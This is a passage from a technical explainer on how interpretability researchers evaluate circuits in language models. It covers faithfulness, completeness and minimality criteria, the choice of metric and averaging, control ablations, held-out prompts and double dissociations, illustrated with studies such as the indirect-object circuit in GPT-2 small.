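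Wang and colleagues use three criteria to detect such omissions. F(C∖K) is the mean logit difference when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit C and also a set K of the circuit's own components, while F(M∖K) is the mean logit difference when the experimenter ablates only K from the full model M.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
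- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A complete circuit and the whole model must therefore respond alike to the same damage. In the two-route example:

| Proposed circuit | K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
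| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example also shows why minimality needs a set K. Ablating one component of C₁ has no effect on the combined circuit, because C₂ still works, so every component looks superfluous. But if C₂ is removed first, as the set K, ablating any component of C₁ lowers the score from 4 to 0. The combined circuit is therefore minimal as well as complete.

Two familiar tests are special cases of completeness. When K is empty, the criterion reduces to faithfulness. When K is the entire circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything ablated, which is close to a test of necessity. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) follow other researchers in basing their definition on the second case, and judge completeness by how badly the model performs without the circuit. This test takes much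 less computation than a search over subsets, but it can miss an omitted route. Suppose C₁ and C₂ both have to pass through a final head v, and the proposed circuit is C₁ plus v. Ablating this circuit removes v and destroys the behaviour, so the circuit passes even though it omits C₂. It fails under the original definition because ablating C₁ alone stops the circuit but leaves the model working through C₂ and v.

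Chen and colleagues trace incompleteness to how components combine. If a later component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), ablating either input has a visible effect. If one input is enough (an OR gate), ablating either has no visible effect, but restoring either on a corrupted prompt does. The smallest faithful circuit therefore keeps one input to each OR gate and drops the rest. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs only one input to each AND gate. Searching for the smallest circuit that passes one of these tests can exclude parts needed to pass the other.

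To fix this, they search with ablation and restoration together. They tested this in GPT-2 small with three search algorithms on three tasks, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone, but the two kinds were about equally faithful. On the indirect-object task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates join duplicate routes. However, the method can mislabel edges if the two searches return circuits of different sizes.

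### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The full circuit of 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, about 13% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. The figure of 87% is the remainder, and it changes considerably under other ways of scoring. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit without the backup name movers, the negative name movers and several minor heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so the smaller circuit was better by faithfulness alone.

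The naive circuit probably scores well partly because some of its omissions cancel out. Ablating both negative name movers in the full circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07, above the intact model's value, so leaving them out of the naive circuit should help offset the loss of heads that raise the score. Comparing the circuit's total logit difference with the model's can't distinguish this cancellation from a circuit that reproduces each contribution.

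Completeness did separate the two circuits, at least on the milder tests. Checking it fully would mean trying all 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets of heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled K in three ways. In the two milder tests, they drew ten sets at random and removed each class of heads in turn. On both, the full circuit stayed close to the model, whereas the naive circuit did much worse. For example, when the name movers are removed, the model loses only 5% of its logit difference, but the naive circuit has nothing to replace them.

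The third method was a greedy search for the most damaging sets of heads. At each step, it considered ten randomly chosen heads from the full circuit and added to K the one that most increased the incompleteness score. The scores reached 3.09, meaning that after the heads in K were removed, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the original logit difference, the effect the circuit was meant to explain. The sets mixed heads from different classes, and one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not say what the failures revealed about the missing mechanism.

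These failures count against the circuit because the definition covers every subset, so searching for bad cases is the appropriate way to test it. The greedy search found similarly large scores for the full and naive circuits, but this doesn't show that the full circuit is no better. Ablating the random sets and the classes, which weren't chosen to produce large scores, revealed a real difference between the two circuits. The definition also sets no threshold for a "small" score, so it is more useful for ranking circuits than for deciding whether one passes.

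All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, with scores of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing one duplicate-token head, with the other two already ablated, lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. For two backup name movers, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after Wang and colleagues had ablated all the name movers and negative name movers.

The criterion uses absolute values, so a head that makes the circuit worse can also pass. When Wang and colleagues ablated the third name mover after the other two, the logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11. The head counts as non-redundant, but this result is not evidence that it helps produce the right name. Researchers can also choose the most favourable K for each head, and the 1% threshold is arbitrary. Later work developed formal hypothesis tests for minimality.

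### Several circuits with perfect scores

The two circuits above differed in size and score, but different circuits can also tie with perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested every possible circuit in a very small network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and checked the output. Eighty-five of the candidates gave the right answer every time.

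Knowing the circuit did not show which algorithm it implemented either. For each of the 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations. They then trained many networks of different sizes on various logic gates, and none had exactly one valid combination of circuit and reading. Larger networks had more combinations, although training a network on several gates at once reduced the number. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

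Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one circuit by choosing the smallest. *How far can observation take us* reports the same problem in an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two neurons. Some of that network's perfect circuits had the same number of edges, arranged differently.

Using more of the four designs can break some ties. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies all four to that smaller network. Several circuits scored perfectly when restored, and several did when ablated. On the two tests that intervened on the complement, one set of neurons scored higher than all the others. This agrees with the argument that restoring a circuit is a lenient test, though the evidence comes from a single tiny network. Several versions of the best circuit, with the same neurons but different edges, still tied on all four tests.

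The result also depended on keeping the interventions realistic. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, changing neurons outside the two leading candidates had little effect as long as the new values stayed within the neurons' normal range. With more extreme values, every candidate failed, including the one eventually chosen.

The problem extends beyond toy models to language models, although these are too large for anyone to try every circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible sets of edges grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between those vectors don't change the prediction. The proof covers only faithfulness and doesn't show how many of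 these circuits would also pass a demanding test of completeness.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. But an alternative circuit does not necessarily implement a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits that a search algorithm had found on systematically varied inputs, and concluded that they differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable.

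## How the size of the effect is measured

Researchers must choose a metric for a behaviour before they can say whether it survives an ablation. Wang and colleagues used the mean logit difference for the indirect-object circuit. Other common metrics can rank the same two ablations in the opposite order.

### What the common scores measure

The *probability difference* is the probability of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one, though some researchers use the correct token's probability alone. *Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the correct token comes out ahead, either of the chosen wrong token or of the whole vocabulary. The *KL divergence* compares the entire outputs of the two models:

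D = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the intact and the ablated model give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the outputs are identical.

Suppose that, in an indirect-object sentence, ablation A removes the signal that a name should come next, while ablation B removes much of the information that distinguishes the two names. The invented figures below assume that neither ablation changes the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

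| Run | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Ablation A | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.938 | 3.40 | 0.058 | 1.08 |
| Ablation B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The logit difference doesn't change under ablation A, because both names lose probability in the same proportion. The KL divergence is about fifteen times as large for A as for B. Accuracy doesn't change under either ablation if it compares only the two names. The right score depends on whether the behaviour under study includes predicting that a name comes next, and so does the choice between zeros and means as replacement values.

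In restoration experiments, the logit difference can rise because the restored activation damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that general damage flattens the model's output, which lowers the score of the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt. For example, the logit difference between the correct and wrong names might be +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt. If restoring an activation disrupts the model so badly that both names get the same logit, the difference rises to 0 and half of the behaviour seems to have returned. Checking each name's probability separately can reveal the mistake.

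Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when scores conflict, because it suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference does so more or less regardless of what the other heads contribute, but its effect on a token's probability depends on how high that probability already is. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%.

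The choice of metric can change where a computation seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

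Accuracy is an even coarser measure, since an ablation that lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 removes 86% of the model's preference without changing its answer. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the fractional fall in the logit difference to the share of answers that change. Accuracy can also exaggerate the importance of one head when several contribute, because the whole effect is attributed to the head that happens to push the model over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to finding one.

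KL divergence measures changes anywhere in the output, including many unrelated to the task. It can also become infinite, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In models such as Pythia-160M, rounding turns some tiny probabilities into zeros, and the formula then divides by zero.

### Floors and ceilings

An ablation can't lower a score that is already at the bottom of its scale. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered 0% of additions and 9% of subtractions correctly, so even an ablation that destroyed the model would barely lower its accuracy on arithmetic. The model already prefers the right name on 99.3% of indirect-object prompts, so removing a head that reduces this preference could raise that figure by at most 0.7 points.

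Because a probability cannot fall below zero, measuring effects as changes in probability can hide a harmful component even when the model performs the task well. Zhang and Nanda corrupted indirect-object sentences by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer changed from "Mary" to "John". They then restored one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of "Mary", counting a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027. But the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted sentences, so no effect could be lower than −0.03.

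One of the two negative name movers had a probability score of −0.022 and went undetected. Both showed up clearly when Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference, which has no lower limit, whereas a probability can't fall below zero. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they could not detect either head from the probability score.

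### Turning the effect into a percentage

A logit difference of 3.1 means little without the intact model's value, so researchers usually report the circuit's value as a percentage of it:

faithfulness = 100% × F(C) / F(M)

The indirect-object circuit's 87% is its average logit difference, 3.10, divided by the full model's, 3.56. A negative value means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, on average. A value above 100% means the circuit's logit difference is larger than the model's, which is a mismatch, not a better result. For instance, removing the two negative name movers from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the model's.

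The simple ratio treats a logit difference of zero as the bottom of the scale, but a model with everything ablated may score higher or lower than that. Mueller and colleagues therefore subtract the score of this empty circuit, F(∅), from both parts:

f = ( F(C) − F(∅) ) / ( F(M) − F(∅) )

If F(M) is 3.5, F(C) is 3.0 and the empty circuit scores 0, both formulas give 86%. If the replacement values come from prompts with the opposite answer, the empty circuit might score −3.5, which would make f 6.5 / 7, or 93%.

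Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the second formula and scored Wang and colleagues' circuit at 96% with mean ablation, 91% with optimal constants and 64% with resampling. Circuits from an automatic method called Edge Pruning scored 149% with mean ablation and 100% with resampling, so resampling alone would have made them seem perfect.

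### Averaging over prompts

The order in which researchers average and divide can change the result just as much. In this example, the circuit's logit difference differs from the model's by the same amount on every prompt.

| Prompt | Intact model | Circuit | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| Second | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 500% |
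| Mean | 2.70 | 2.57 | −0.13 | 227% |

The *ratio of means* is 2.57 divided by 2.70, or 95%. The *mean of ratios* is the average of the last column, or 227%. It is that high almost entirely because of the third prompt, where the model has hardly any preference to reproduce. The 95% is misleading too. It overstates how closely the circuit matches the model, because the circuit's excess on the third prompt cancels one of its shortfalls. If we ignore the signs, the gaps between the circuit and the model add up to 1.2, compared with a total of 8.1 for the model, so the circuit is off by 15% rather than 5%.

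### The indirect-object circuit re-scored

Wang and colleagues reported a ratio of means from one experiment, in which they ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with means and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices to see how much the score depended on them.

| Choice | Higher faithfulness | Lower faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Parts ablated | Edges | Whole heads |
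| Replacement value | Means | Resampled activations (a significant difference only for whole heads) |
| Token positions | Following the circuit's listed positions | Ablating at every position |
| Order of names | "John and Mary … John" | "Mary and John … John" |
| Reference set for the means | Larger | Smaller |
| Averaging | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at the listed positions produced a median well above 100%. This is the most worrying result, because this combination matches how Wang and colleagues specified their circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

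The score also varied greatly between prompts, even with the method fixed. When whole heads were ablated using means, the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good average may partly come from very high scores offsetting very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. They found similar variation between prompts in the circuit for documenting Python functions, where they measured the probability of the correct answer.

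### Are the extreme scores harmless?

A score of 30,000% sounds like a catastrophic failure, but a circuit with an ordinary logit difference of 3 would get it on any prompt where the model's own value was 0.01. Wu and colleagues argue that most extreme scores arise in this way. They measure the effect on a prompt, Q, as the change in the model's output score between the corrupted and the clean version, and define unfaithfulness as

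U = | 1 − Q(C) / Q(M) |

U might vary because a circuit chosen by averaging over many prompts suits some of them badly. To test this, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit of fixed size for each prompt, but U still varied widely. On one set of subject-verb agreement prompts, most of GPT-2 small's circuits scored close to zero, but one scored about 20. Adding edges didn't reliably improve the score. For the prompt with the score of about 20, U was 0.267 with 31 edges and around 80 in a larger circuit, because a poor circuit can match the model on a single prompt by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each circuit the worst score among all circuits of its size or larger.

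Wu and colleagues found that U tended to be highest on the prompts where the model's effect was smallest. The plain gap, |Q(C) − Q(M)|, tended to be smaller on those prompts, but it should have been large if the extreme scores had come from badly broken circuits. The pattern generally held for three tasks in two models. However, when they checked the plain gap more widely, they excluded the prompts with the largest effects, because on the year-comparison task the gap first rose with the effect and then fell.

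This largely explains the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It is also a good reason to avoid the mean of ratios. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means instead, which gives little weight to prompts with small effects. But extreme outliers hardly affect a median or an interquartile range, so they can't explain a median well above 100% or an interquartile range of 50 points. Wu and colleagues also studied circuits found by automatic searches and did not re-score the original 26 heads.

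Wu and colleagues' explanation also suggests that division by a small number accounts for only part of the variation. On prompts with small effects, the contributions of the most important edges shrink more than those of the minor ones, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges leaves out a larger share of what produces the effect. They call the resulting variation "largely benign", which is reasonable if small effects don't matter much. But researchers who want to know how the model handles difficult prompts need to study the missing share.

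For example, the ratio of means barely reflects the model's mistakes. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225 of 26,000 prompts. They report that Wang and colleagues' circuit, which scored 96% with mean ablation, gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. When the circuit disagreed with the model's wrong answer, it usually chose the correct name.

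Small logit differences don't fully explain this failure. Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that the model had given by equally narrow margins, and the circuit still reproduced the mistakes less often. They then made 63 additions to the circuit, each restoring an omitted head at a particular position. This raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. With only two names to choose from, any change that favours the repeated name will reproduce more mistakes, but the restored heads did better than both a simple shift towards that name and the same number of random additions. The original circuit was therefore missing components that influence the model's choice on these prompts.

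### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A single percentage also depends on how large the circuit is, and a circuit that contains the whole model scores 100%. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, therefore scores a search method by the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If k is the share of edges and f(k) the faithfulness of the circuit of that size, the two main scores are

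CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(k) | dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. Mueller and colleagues approximate these areas by joining the ten measured points with straight lines. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards a method for finding components that improve performance, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, and 0 is best. Leaving out the negative name movers can improve CPR while making CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals legitimate, but point out that earlier studies often mixed them, searching for any component with an effect and then scoring the result as if only helpful ones counted.

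Circuits made of different parts can be compared by converting every part into edges. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and one neuron out of a component's 1,000 counts as a thousandth of each. Circuits made of whole components therefore have high edge counts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one method had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.36 when it selected whole components.

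Large circuits dominate both scores because the area is taken over k itself. Sizes up to 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range, while sizes from 50% to 100% cover half of it. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the entire model gets a CMD of about 0.75, which is what random circuits scored in GPT-2 small. A method whose circuits recover nothing below 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from there on gets 0.007. If the match begins only at 10%, the CMD is 0.074, which is still low even though a circuit with a tenth of the model's edges explains far less than one with a hundredth.

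A faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher, even when they are the same size. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made variants of known circuits by swapping some components for others. They counted a variant as better if it gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts, with activations outside the circuit resampled. On the indirect-object task, KL divergence ranked the worse variant higher in 6.1% of pairs with resampling, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation. For circuits found by four automatic search methods, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs with resampling. They also found such reversals with logit and probability differences.

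The figures for mean and zero ablation partly reflect the design, because the standard for "better" used resampling. Some reversals are also unavoidable when one score compares whole distributions and the other only top answers. The 6.1% is a fairer figure, and in those pairs the preferred variant's agreement with the model was only 2.75 percentage points lower on average. Losses were much larger with zero ablation. On the year-comparison task, selecting by KL divergence gave the worse variant in 53.4% of pairs, lowering agreement by an average of about 26 points. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore a weak reason to prefer one circuit over another of the same size, especially if the score comes from only one kind of ablation.

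## Controls: ablating other components and testing other tasks

Ablating a circuit usually lowers the score on any metric, but ablating other components can lower it almost as much. Li and Subramani found this in OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. In the last stage of training, the model answered 93–98% of the questions correctly. Ablating the largest circuit they tried for this task cut accuracy to 28–30%, close to guessing, but ablating an equally large random set of other components also cut it, to 38–63%. For a smaller circuit, ablating the random set lowered accuracy as much as ablating the circuit did.

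A control ablation measures this general damage. If S is a set of components outside the circuit C, the effect of C beyond the control is

[F(M) − F(M∖C)] − [F(M) − F(M∖S)] = F(M∖S) − F(M∖C)

The intact model's score cancels out, so the comparison measures how much worse the model does without the circuit than without the control components S, usually averaged over many random choices of S.

### What each kind of control rules out

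The choice of S determines which rival explanations the comparison removes. The table runs from the loosest kind of control to the strictest.

| Control set | How the experimenter draws it | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any components outside the circuit | Ablation disrupts the model wherever it happens | The circuit may simply be bigger |
| Size-matched | The same number of components of each type | Removing that much of the model is harmful | The circuit may sit in layers where any damage is costly |
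| Layer-matched | The same number from each layer | Damage to those layers is harmful | The circuit's components may share a property that makes them costly to remove |
| Property-matched | The same layers and a similar value of some property, such as attention to one part of the prompt | Removing any components with that property is harmful | Properties that nobody measured |

The layer of an ablated component matters because every later component can use its output, so damage to the first layers spreads furthest. Controls matched for size must also match the type of component, because an MLP layer does far more computation than a single attention head.

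*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the property used to match control heads. Ablating one head in layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar-sized activations, but 1.2 times as much as ablating heads whose output matrices had a similar norm (overall size). A head with a large output matrix can write more into the residual stream, so removing it may do more damage regardless of what it computes. However, the norm did not significantly predict the damage across all 32 heads in that layer, so this explanation is not established.

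A stricter control isn't always better, because heads matched closely to the circuit can be part of the same mechanism. In the invented example of "The keys to the cabinet", mean-ablating the five circuit heads reduced the logit difference by 3.0, and ablating five others from the same layers reduced it by 0.4. Suppose the circuit heads all attend to "keys", and ablating five heads outside the circuit that also attend to "keys" reduces it by 2.1. The gap between circuit and control then shrinks from 2.6 to 0.9. This may be because ablating any heads that attend to "keys" tends to have a large effect, or because the control heads also help to make the verb agree, in which case the original circuit was incomplete.

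### Choosing heads on some prompts and testing them on others

Researchers usually choose a circuit's components because ablating them had large effects on a set of prompts. Comparing these components with controls on the same prompts is therefore unfair, because the controls weren't selected this way.

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on a task, but measurement noise gives each an apparent effect with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the five highest-scoring heads will average about 0.11, while five random heads will average about zero. On new prompts, both groups will average about zero, because only noise raised the selected heads' scores. To avoid this bias, researchers can split the prompts before measuring anything, select components on one part (the discovery set) and measure their effects on the other (the held-out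 set).

Huang corrected the misplaced ablation in the existing program, then ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts from the copying task and tested the top five on another 100. No control could have fixed the misplaced ablation, because the same code would have zeroed the wrong numbers for the control heads too. Each prompt has four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, such as "river stone happy lamp. river stone happy", where the right next word is "lamp". Huang measured a head's effect as the fall in the log probability of the right word after zeroing that head.

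Huang used two controls, each with 1,000 draws of five heads. The first drew from the whole model. The second drew as many heads from each layer as the selected set had there, but excluded the selected heads. For example, it replaced the three selected heads in the first layer with three of that layer's other nine. Huang then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads.

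| Average effect in nats (natural-log units) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, held-out copying prompts | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A fall of 0.412 nats lowers the right word's probability by about a third. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind produced as large a fall, so neither general damage nor the choice of layers explains the effect. Chance features of the prompts used to select the heads don't explain it either, because the heads' ranking was almost the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). However, all these figures are averages of single-head ablations. Huang never removed five heads together, so the experiment shows that the selected heads matter more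 individually than others do, but it doesn't measure their combined effect.

The comparison with arithmetic is weaker. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly but none of 200 simple additions. Accuracy on addition could not fall any further, so Huang used log probability for both tasks. The figures imply that ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log probability of the right sum by 0.27 nats on average, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which makes a general role plausible.

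Huang had committed to reporting the larger rerun, which used 500 prompts per task, whatever the outcome. The selected heads still beat both controls on copying, but their advantage on copying over arithmetic shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats, and about a quarter of the random draws matched or exceeded that. The advantage was clear in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), but that model couldn't add either. A task the model can't do makes a poor control even though log probability removes the floor from the metric, because there is no working behaviour for an ablation to damage.

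### When two matched controls disagree

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Researchers often look for their "visual" heads by ranking heads on how strongly they attend to the relevant part of a picture. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, drawn from different combinations of question wording, pictures and the tokens whose attention they measured.

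They compared each set of heads with 20 random sets matched by layer and 20 matched by both layer and attention to images. To match attention, they ranked the heads by how much they attend to images, divided the ranking into fifths, and replaced each head with one from the same fifth. They ran two interventions. *Masking* stops the heads from attending to the image, so it ablates only what they take from it. *Steering* forces the heads to attend to a chosen region, and the score measures how far the answer follows that region.

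| Intervention | Result against the two controls | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Beat every draw of both | 7 |
| Masking | Beat every attention-matched draw, but not every layer-matched one | 1 |
| Masking | Failed against both | 4 |
| Steering | Beat every attention-matched draw, but not every layer-matched one | 4 |
| Steering | Failed against both | 8 |

The steering results are odd, because matching on attention as well as layer should make the control harder to beat. Yet one of the four sets that beat every attention-matched draw did no better than six of the 20 layer-matched draws. This is probably because attention to the image had almost no relation to how well random heads steered the model (correlations were below 0.09), so matching on it didn't rule out any real rival explanation. Individual layer-matched sets also scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, and with such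 a wide spread, two batches of 20 draws can easily give different results. Researchers who ran only the attention-matched control would have reported four successes that the simpler control doesn't support.

The masking results are much firmer. Kadir and Sonntag scored each set by how much masking it lowered the probability of the right answer when the picture showed the object in question, minus the drop when the picture showed something unrelated. The two strongest sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 layer-matched sets they drew for each.

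They also tested rival explanations using extreme cases. If attention to images were enough to explain the drop, masking the 100 heads that attend most to images should have caused a large drop, but the score was −0.002. This test is more convincing than the attention-matched control, which sorted heads only into fifths, so even heads in the top fifth could differ widely in how much they attend to images. Masking whole layers, or 400 random heads, gave scores of at most 0.025.

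### Random edges and highly ranked edges

When a circuit consists of edges, the controls are sets of edges too. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living agents and inanimate causes. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". For each of four models, they compared the smallest tested circuit that reached 85% faithfulness with random edges, matched to the circuit's edges by type and layer where possible.

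The circuits outscored random edges by 87.6 percentage points in GPT-2 small, 93.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, 87.9 in Gemma 3 4B and 85.6 in Qwen 3 4B. These gaps are about as large as the circuits' own scores, so the random edges recovered almost nothing. This rules out the explanation that any circuit of this size would work, but the test is easy to pass because a behaviour may depend on an unbroken path from the words to the output, which random edges are unlikely to form.

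Punzo and colleagues also used a harder control. They ablated the 20 edges that their search had ranked highest, which lowered faithfulness to 1–6%. They then ablated other sets of 20 edges from ranks 21 to 200, in blocks of consecutive ranks and in 100 random samples. Even the most damaging of these sets left faithfulness at 58–74%, depending on the model. The top 20 are therefore unusual even among highly ranked edges.

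But one of the highest-scoring connections in these small cores runs from the input to the first MLP layer. Punzo and colleagues ablated an edge by replacing its activation with the one from the paired sentence, which differs only in its verb. Doing this so close to the input is almost the same as changing "inspected" to "flooded" in the prompt. The model's preference should then change no matter where the model computes which kind of noun fits, so this part of the effect is weak evidence about the location. Sampling more control edges wouldn't fix this.

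Testing a circuit on held-out prompts protects against a lucky choice of prompts, but it can't show that the circuit works beyond the kind of prompt used to find it. Punzo and colleagues used 500 sentence pairs to find each circuit and at least 3,800 others to test it, but all the pairs came from one template and the same lists of nouns and verbs. When they took sentences from another dataset and used names as the possible answers, the circuits preferred the right kind of name only 5–52% of the time, compared with 84–94% for the full models.

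### Control tasks and the double dissociation

A component that the model uses for all kinds of text can pass every control described so far, so researchers also need control tasks to show that a circuit is specific to one task. For example, if they have one circuit for subject-verb agreement and another for arithmetic, they can ablate each circuit in turn and measure the model's accuracy on both tasks.

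| Ablated | Agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 90% |
| Agreement circuit | 40% | 87% |
| Arithmetic circuit | 92% | 35% |

Ablating the agreement circuit lowers the model's score by 55 points on agreement and 3 on arithmetic. Neuropsychologists call such a result a single dissociation. By itself, it could mean that agreement is the more fragile task, so that almost any damage would affect it first. But ablating the arithmetic circuit lowers the score by 55 points on arithmetic and 3 on agreement. If agreement were just more fragile, its score should have fallen more in both experiments.

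Together, the two results form a double dissociation, a term the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Researchers infer from this pattern that the two areas function relatively independently.

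Some go further and infer that each area is a separate module. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a large body of work against this inference, which shows that double dissociations can also arise in networks whose functions are spread over many shared units. This objection applies directly to artificial networks, where two sets of neurons may each matter more for a different task without either being a self-contained mechanism.

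Specificity also depends on which tasks researchers test. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. A selective deficit can therefore show which of the tested tasks need a part, but not what the part does.

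Researchers can compare the accuracies in the table along a row or down a column. Huang compares along a row, to see whether ablating these heads harms copying more than arithmetic. The answer depends on whether the two tasks are equally sensitive to damage. Comparing down a column shows whether agreement suffers more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. This keeps the task fixed, so researchers don't have to compare drops on different scales. The other task's circuit is also a demanding control, because its components were selected for their importance to that task.

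### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Li and Subramani read down the columns for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, the colour questions, and two sets of science questions. If Δ(A, B) is the accuracy lost on task A after ablating task B's circuit, then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

A gap near zero means that task A suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another's. They also measured necessity against a random control of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP layers:

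necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

A third measure, consistency, shows whether the model uses the same components from one prompt to the next. For each task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 prompts as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. They measured all the ablation effects on 200 other prompts.

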